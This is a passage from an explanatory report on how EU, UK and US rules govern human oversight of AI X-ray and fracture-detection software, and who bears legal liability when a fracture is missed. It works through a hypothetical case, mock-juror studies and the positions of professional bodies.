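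MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) gives the industry's view that two sets of rules add paperwork and delay without making patients safer. The trade association wants to move the AI requirements into device law, which the EU is revising. The Commission proposed a version of this in December 2025. The association has a point about duplication in areas such as risk management and technical files. Its argument is weaker on oversight, because device law concentrates on the product, while Article 26 of the AI Act puts a duty on the hospital that uses it.

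A duty concerning staff's AI literacy already applies, but the same 2026 law softened it. Makers and hospitals previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to help staff develop it, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### The United Kingdom: software as equipment

British law comes closest to requiring a person to read the X-ray. Under the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, known as IR(ME)R, the employer must make sure that an "operator" records a clinical evaluation of every exposure. The employer must have trained, assessed and formally authorised the operator for this task. Since October 2024, the version for England, Scotland and Wales has defined equipment to include software that directly assists with this evaluation. Northern Ireland had not adopted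 the change by August 2026.

The Society of Radiographers' *SoR issues update on Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2024* concludes that software can't be the operator. The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* states that such software "cannot be used autonomously". Clinical experts told NICE the same about fracture tools when it was preparing its guidance. The pathway that Nash and colleagues propose for autonomous chest X-ray reports would therefore need a change in the law or in how the government interprets it.

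Under the Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R* (2026), joint guidance with the Society of Radiographers, physicists and the UK's radiation protection experts, any assessment of an image that affects the patient's treatment should count as a clinical evaluation, wherever it takes place. An emergency nurse who decides on a splint after looking at an X-ray is therefore an operator and needs the corresponding training and authorisation.

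A radiographer who sent patients home after a negative result would presumably be one too. The Society's earlier advice describes a radiographer's preliminary evaluation as helping with someone else's evaluation. That description fits a comment passed to an emergency doctor, but it fits a decision that ends the visit much less well.

The joint guidance includes a scenario in which emergency department nurses and doctors use fracture software. They are trained on both X-rays and the tool, and they should evaluate "the complete study and all associated images", not only the parts the software highlights. In another scenario, the department first runs the tool in shadow mode, then audits it continuously and assigns a radiologist to oversee its use. The employer must keep an inventory of such software that records each product's current version and year of installation, which would help an investigator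 identify the version that missed a fracture.

According to the guidance, a signature shows that the person takes responsibility for that specific task. They may delegate the work to a competent colleague but remain responsible for it, so they must still oversee, review or check it and sign for it. The guidance doesn't set a minimum viewing time or require the reader to look at the image before seeing the software's result. NICE's committee suggested looking at the image first as a possible protection against over-reliance on the software.

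### The British commission's proposals

The UK may soon change how it regulates the software, but it will probably still require a person to oversee it. The medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) set up a national commission on AI in healthcare in 2025. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the press release for the commission's report of 10 September 2026, describes a staged authorisation modelled on learner drivers' L-plates. New products would enter use under close supervision and gain wider permission as evidence built up. The commission also wants monitoring throughout a product's life, public information about safety problems, and stronger powers for the MHRA.

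HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that contracts between makers and hospitals should state which risk controls each side will provide, so that frontline staff aren't "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Hospitals would also get tools for judging whether they are ready to use a product, which could prompt them to discuss training and time before buying it. According to the charity Patient Safety Learning, health professionals told the commission that a lack of AI training can increase automation bias.

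These recommendations are not yet law. According to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a separate response will come from across government. The commission consulted more than 12,000 people and found that public support for AI depends on meaningful human oversight, among other conditions. A government that wanted to permit autonomous reading would have to take this finding into account.

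### What professional bodies want

Professional bodies mostly oppose leaving the software unsupervised. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has issued position statements on autonomous and generative AI, and its president, John Slavotinek, asks members to supervise such tools closely (AuntMinnie, *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*). In Britain, the Society of Radiographers and the bodies representing radiologists and medical physicists jointly call for clinicians to lead the introduction of AI, with a properly trained and funded workforce and consistent regulation (Society of Radiographers, *The AI healthcare ‘revolution’ must be led by expert clinicians*, 2026).

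These bodies know the work well, but they also represent people whose jobs depend on the answer. Their case for supervision is strongest where they specify what the supervisor must be able to do. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) goes further than most. It argues that a clinician's review of the output works only if the clinician understands the system well enough to use it properly, and that oversight must extend beyond the moment of decision.

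### Does a five-second look satisfy the rules?

A doctor who looks at a wrist X-ray for five seconds doesn't break the FDA's rules, because those rules apply to the software's maker. The regulation covering BoneView states that the software is no substitute for a complete review, but the FDA doesn't inspect how individual doctors read X-rays. A state medical board might object to careless work, and a court might too if the patient sued.

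In the EU, even after 2028, one hurried reading would probably not breach the AI Act. The maker could point to its warnings about over-reliance, and the hospital could show that it had appointed a trained doctor with the power to override the software. The hospital would be at greater legal risk if it gave its doctors so many X-rays that they had only five seconds for each. A lawyer could then argue that it had failed to provide the "necessary support" the Act requires, though no court has yet decided what that term means.

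The British rules give the clearest grounds for objection. A doctor who only checked whether the AI had drawn a box has not evaluated the complete study, even if they signed the report. But a doctor who looked at the bones very quickly may have done enough to meet the letter of the law, and their report would be identical.

Reading time alone can't distinguish a careful review from a cursory one. An experienced reader may recognise a badly displaced fracture at a glance, but five seconds on a three-image wrist examination leaves less than two seconds per image. If the hospital's computer system records when a reader opens and signs each examination, the hospital can check for a pattern. Hundreds of such short readings would be much better evidence of a problem than one. Readers could easily evade a legal minimum time by leaving the image open.

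A missed fracture wouldn't necessarily prompt a radiation inspection. The joint guidance gives the example of a broken foot that nobody detected on an X-ray, which led to physiotherapy and further damage. The hospital would have to be open with the patient about the mistake, but it wouldn't have to report a radiation incident under IR(ME)R, because the patient received the intended dose. An inspector would be more likely to learn about hurried reading from the hospital's own audits, which the regulations require.

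Those audits would need to measure how many of the software's misses the human readers catch. None of the three regulatory systems requires a hospital to report that figure to a regulator.

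## Who answers for a missed finding?

In England, if a hospital's software and a member of its staff both missed a fracture, the hospital would usually pay compensation, provided the patient could prove that careless treatment caused harm. The software's maker is harder to sue in Britain than it will be in the European Union, where new rules on defective products apply from 9 December 2026. Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so lawyers mostly have to predict outcomes from older law.

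### A missed finger fracture

Suppose an English hospital copies the Norwegian pathway in which radiographers send patients home after a negative result. One evening, a carpenter traps his finger in a car door. A nurse practitioner examines him and requests an X-ray. The software marks nothing, and the radiographer looks at the images, agrees and sends him home. He uses the hand that night, and the broken pieces of bone move apart. The next morning, a radiologist sees the fracture on the same images. The carpenter needs an operation that he might have avoided with a splint, and his finger stays stiff.

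| | What they controlled | Their duty | What the carpenter would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographer | The check of the images and the decision to send him home | To evaluate the images with the skill the task requires | A competent person in that role would have seen the fracture or kept him for a doctor |
| Nurse practitioner (the referring clinician) | The examination and the details on the request | To examine him properly and pass on what matters | The nurse missed or left out a warning sign, such as a fingertip he couldn't straighten |
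| Radiologist | The report the next morning | To report accurately and get urgent findings to someone who can act | The report was late, wrong or never passed on, and this made the injury worse |
| Hospital | The choice of tool, the pathway, training, staffing and the timing of reports | To see that patients receive reasonable care | An employee was negligent, or the pathway itself was unsafe |
| Manufacturer | The design, threshold, testing, instructions and updates | To take reasonable care and not to supply a defective product | The software was defective or carelessly made, and this caused the injury |

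The radiologist is unlikely to be held liable, having found the fracture at the first opportunity. The nurse risks liability only if the examination gave a reason not to rely on the X-ray. The other parties who might be liable are the radiographer, the hospital and the manufacturer.

### Negligence by a professional

To win a negligence claim, the carpenter must prove that the radiographer owed him a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused his injury. English courts set the standard with the Bolam test, under which professionals are not negligent if a responsible body of their peers would have acted the same way. A later case, Bolitho, added that the peers' opinion must withstand logical analysis.

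The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal panel, has considered how these tests apply to AI. According to *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co's account of the panel's statement, the Bolam test is likely to remain central. The statement doesn't bind courts, but another law firm, Mills & Reeve, expects it to be highly influential.

Expert witnesses would therefore look at the finger X-ray and tell the court whether a competent person doing this job should have seen the fracture. The claim against the radiographer would probably fail if the fracture was a hairline crack that many would miss, but would probably succeed if the bone was visibly displaced.

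The software's negative result would be a weak excuse for missing a finding. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, advises clinicians always to check an AI result before making a clinical decision. The Taskforce also thinks that people who don't understand a tool well enough will struggle to show they used it with reasonable care. A radiographer who had not been trained to send patients home would find it hard to defend a mistake, and so would the hospital that assigned the task.

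The carpenter must also prove that better care would probably have made a difference. If a splint that evening would have kept the bone in place in only 40% of such fractures, he would lose however careless the radiographer was, because the bone would probably have moved anyway. If the figure were 60%, he could win full compensation for the operation and the stiff finger. A next-day check therefore protects the hospital as well as the patient, since one night's delay often does no provable damage.

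### The employer's liability

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for negligence that its staff commit in the course of their work. The carpenter could therefore sue the hospital for the radiographer's mistake without proving that its managers did anything wrong.

The hospital also has its own duty to see that patients receive reasonable care, and it can't pass that duty on to a supplier. Clyde & Co concludes that an NHS hospital is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the AI was defective. The carpenter could criticise the pathway directly, for instance because it had no exception for injuries that an X-ray shows poorly, or because nobody had tested the tool on fingers.

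NHS Resolution considers it far more likely that patients will sue the NHS organisation than the developer. Its scheme covers negligence claims involving AI, so the radiographer would not normally pay the compensation. The hospital could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, either under their contract or through a 1978 law that lets one liable party claim a contribution from another. It would be less likely to succeed if it had agreed in the contract to bear the risk.

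### Product liability in Britain

Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable even if it wasn't careless. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

In Great Britain, the carpenter would first have to show that the software is a product. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 mainly covers physical goods. Clyde & Co suggests that X-ray equipment with built-in AI might qualify but that a chatbot used by a doctor might not. Fracture-detection software that runs in the cloud seems closer to the chatbot. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, is reviewing the definition of a product.

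If the fracture was so faint that the radiographer could reasonably miss it, the negligence claim against the radiographer fails. If the software isn't a product, the strict liability claim fails too. The carpenter could still argue that the pathway was unsafe or that the manufacturer was careless, but he would need evidence about testing and design that he doesn't have. He might well receive nothing for an injury that a better tool would have prevented.

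### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) closes part of that gap. According to Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), it expressly treats software as a product, including standalone AI. Manufacturers can't use contracts to exclude their liability. A court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if this is at least probable but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Patients can still sue for negligence or breach of contract under national law.

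Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A tool that a hospital installed in 2023 therefore stays under the old rules even if the injury happens after that date, although a substantial update might bring it under the new ones.

Many countries were also behind schedule. In August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed the necessary national laws. Another 12 countries had drafts, and the other 12 had not published one. Medical Protection expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland too, which would give patients in Belfast a legal route that patients in London don't have.

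Even in the EU, a miss doesn't prove a defect, because a product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. By its manufacturer's figures, BoneView misses about seven in every 100 fractures in adults while working as described. The carpenter would have a better case if it missed far more finger fractures than the instructions suggested, or if an update had made it worse. The directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence in an understandable form, which would help him find out.

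### If one fact were different

If the software had correctly marked the fracture and the radiographer had dismissed the mark, the manufacturer would have done its part, and the marked copy in the hospital's archive would become evidence against the radiographer. There can be good reasons to dismiss a mark, such as an old fracture in the same place, but the radiographer would have to convince a court of them months or years later. NHS Resolution advises staff to document why they followed or overrode the AI.

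**The hospital used the tool outside its stated purpose.** If the patient had been under two, BoneView's minimum age, the manufacturer could point to its instructions and would be in a strong position unless it had encouraged such use or could easily have foreseen it. The hospital would have to explain why its pathway allowed the tool to be used on children that young. If the pathway excluded them and the radiographer ignored the rule, the hospital would probably still pay. NHS Resolution's cover still applies when staff use AI in unapproved ways to treat NHS patients in the course of their employment. But if someone wilfully departs from the rules and this leads to criminal charges of gross negligence, NHS Resolution's schemes don't pay for the defence.

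If a radiologist had not checked the X-ray the next day, the carpenter might not have learned about the fracture until he came back weeks later. It would be easier to prove that this longer delay caused harm, and the hospital would have to justify relying on the radiographer alone. If no person had looked at the X-ray, the hospital would also have ignored the British government's guidance that such software cannot work autonomously. In an EU country that allowed autonomous reading, there would be no human reader to blame, so the claim would focus on the manufacturer and the hospital's decision to use the tool.

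### What mock jurors decided

The override version of the case has attracted the most research. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University asked 1,334 members of the public to act as jurors in one of two invented lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed on a CT scan. In the other, the missed finding was lung cancer, and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied what the participants learned about AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share in each group who sided with the patient:

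| What the jurors learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the finding | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors found against the radiologist about 17 percentage points more often when AI had found the bleed than when no AI was used. When AI had also missed the bleed, the rate did not differ significantly from the rate without AI. The original carpenter case resembles this second situation, so the software's miss would probably make little difference to how such a jury judged the radiographer.

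Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic once they know it makes mistakes. That fits the 50% error rate. The 1% rate may have worked in the opposite way, because jurors learned from it that the AI is nearly always right when it finds nothing, which makes agreeing with the AI more reasonable. The error rates mattered much less in the cancer case, so a defence lawyer couldn't rely on them.

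A 2026 follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the order of reading matters. All 282 participants read about the brain bleed that AI had found and the radiologist had missed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with it. In the single-reading version, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the double-reading version. The second figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist with no AI.

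It isn't clear whether jurors gave credit for the extra look or for the independent opinion. It is also unknown whether reading twice would help when the AI had missed the finding too (AJMC, 2026). In several of the experiments on deference, reading first did little to help readers catch the software's errors, so a hospital that adopts this practice might reduce its legal risk more than the risk to patients.

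These participants read short descriptions and didn't hear witnesses or argue with other jurors. English courts also decide clinical negligence claims without a jury. German judges rely heavily on independent medical experts. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested whether such experts judge differently, using a case about the dose of a cancer drug. They repeated a 2021 American experiment and added German participants. People rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

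Participants in both countries were harder on doctors who rejected AI advice to give the standard dose than on those who accepted it. Rejecting that advice also meant departing from normal treatment, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of going against the AI. Comparing doctors who gave the same unusual dose isolates it better. The 248 German doctors rated this decision 6.07 if the AI had recommended it and 5.31 if the AI had advised the standard dose. Among 1,202 American adults, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. German adults' ratings did not differ significantly. Medical training evidently doesn't stop people from judging a colleague more favourably for following the AI's advice, at least for drug doses.

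### Pressure to agree or to order more tests

A radiologist who knows about these results has a reason to accept the software's marks. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Accepting a false mark will rarely lead to a lawsuit, but dismissing a true one might.

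Clinicians who doubt an AI mark could instead order another test. Bernstein warns of this in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), because extra scans cost money and worry patients. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with only 20 fractures, if clinicians ordered a scan for every mark they would otherwise have dismissed, up to 98 patients could be scanned for a bone that isn't broken.

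The threat of a lawsuit puts less pressure on readers when the AI misses a finding, which is when they most need it. The mock jurors treated a radiologist who missed a finding that the AI also missed much like one who had worked without AI. Readers therefore have no additional legal reason to search the unmarked images, although mammogram readers found far fewer of the cancers that their tool had missed.

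Manufacturers face incentives too. In an economic analysis, *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) points out that developers can design both the medical advice and the record on which later liability depends. For example, a company could have its software draw a faint "doubt" box around almost everything. The software would then have flagged nearly every fracture that ended up in court, and clinicians would have to answer for each box they had dismissed.

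Avoiding AI may not be a safe choice either. The UK Taskforce says a court might criticise a radiologist for not using a system effective at finding tumours, if there was no logical reason for the omission. This argument would be difficult to make today for most chest and bone X-rays, because the measured benefit of the software is small.

### Cases that have reached court

NHS Resolution says that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for treatment involving AI. The few known American lawsuits concern other kinds of software:

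- In Alabama, a family sued after a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the developer was not liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.
- In Texas, two patients had strokes after sinus surgery in which the surgeons used TruDi, a navigation system with AI features. They say that it contributed to their injuries, which the company that owns its manufacturer denies. In September 2026, an appeal court refused a request by the manufacturer, Acclarent, concerning blacked-out parts of documents, as the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports. The court did not rule on whether the system caused the strokes.

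The Alabama decision shows why the wording of a licence matters. If every supplier writes into its licence that the clinician decides, a hospital may accept the risk by installing the software. The EU directive forbids manufacturers from limiting their liability to an injured person in this way.

Lawsuits also lag behind new technology. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites figures from Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuits came more than ten years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight years after CT and four years after MRI. Most malpractice claims end in private settlements, so some disputes over AI-assisted X-rays may already have ended without a public record.

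When such a case does reach a jury, hindsight will put the radiologist at a disadvantage. The same review quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed in the 1990s that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it themselves and find it hard to forgive a specialist for missing it. A box that the software drew at the time would clearly show jurors the abnormality.

### Is it fair to blame the person who acted?

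Fergus Gleeson, the Oxford professor who called for national training, expects the clinician to take the blame. "If you act on an algorithm and something goes wrong, you will be responsible," he told the 2026 European congress, according to AuntMinnieEurope. He compared suing the developer to blaming a social media platform for what its users post, which rarely succeeds in court. He also thinks departments will probably have to register which algorithms they use, what each has been shown to do and which ones their staff have been trained to use.

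Medical Protection, which supports more than 300,000 healthcare professionals when they face claims, also warns that clinicians could unfairly become a "liability sink" for faults in software they neither designed nor fully understand. In one of its invented cases, an AI clears the chest X-ray of a man with a cough. A radiologist, reassured by that result, misses a lung cancer, and the man dies. Medical Protection argues that the developer should share the liability. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, quoted by Bettelheim, say that people see the human operator as in control, so "responsibility unduly shifts" to that person.

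Gleeson is probably right to predict that claims will start with the care the patient received. The prediction is less accurate about who will pay in the NHS, where the employer normally would. It may also go out of date in the EU, where the directive makes it easier to sue a manufacturer. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, already sees American courts concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

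The objection has strong experimental support. Radiographers at Bærum accepted two-thirds of BoneView's wrong results, so a rule that blames them each time would punish ordinary human behaviour. In principle, the Bolam test already protects them, because an error that most competent colleagues would make isn't negligent. But experts who know where the fracture is may overestimate how many colleagues would have found it. A hospital could give the court better evidence by placing the X-ray, with its original negative result, among other X-rays, showing the set to several radiographers, and counting how many miss the fracture.

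Medical Protection's example is less persuasive than its general argument. A later review of the man's X-ray found an abnormality that should have led to further tests, so the radiologist may have been careless with or without AI. Making the developer pay a share would be reasonable if its software was defective, but it wouldn't excuse the radiologist from examining the image. Medical Protection also has an interest in developers sharing liability, since it helps doctors with these claims.

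### What the professional bodies ask for

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants the most protection for doctors. In November 2026, it called for federal and state laws to shield doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits. The AMA would make organisations responsible for harmful errors by any AI product they require staff to use.

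That last demand fits the carpenter's case well, because a radiographer who must use the hospital's tool on the hospital's pathway has little say in either. The shield is harder to apply because BoneView's intended use includes a person who looks at the image, and a reader who merely glances at it may not have used the software as intended. A court would have to decide how much checking the shield requires. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, describes a related AMA paper that gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities.

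Medical Protection asks the British government to treat AI systems as products subject to strict liability, along the lines of the EU directive. This would help the patient more than protecting clinicians from liability, which removes one defendant without guaranteeing another.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) calls for a national deliberation on liability that includes patients and industry, and lists several proposals without choosing one. The manufacturer could share liability with the hospital or with the government, or bear it alone when a tool works autonomously. Some of the College's members believe the clinician should always keep some responsibility. Radiologists were also divided in a European Society of Radiology survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving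 AI and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

The College wanted Britain's national commission on AI in healthcare to lead the deliberation. The commission's minutes record that its members considered unclear liability a significant obstacle to adoption. The commission has since recommended contracts between manufacturers and hospitals, but these can't determine what a patient has to prove.
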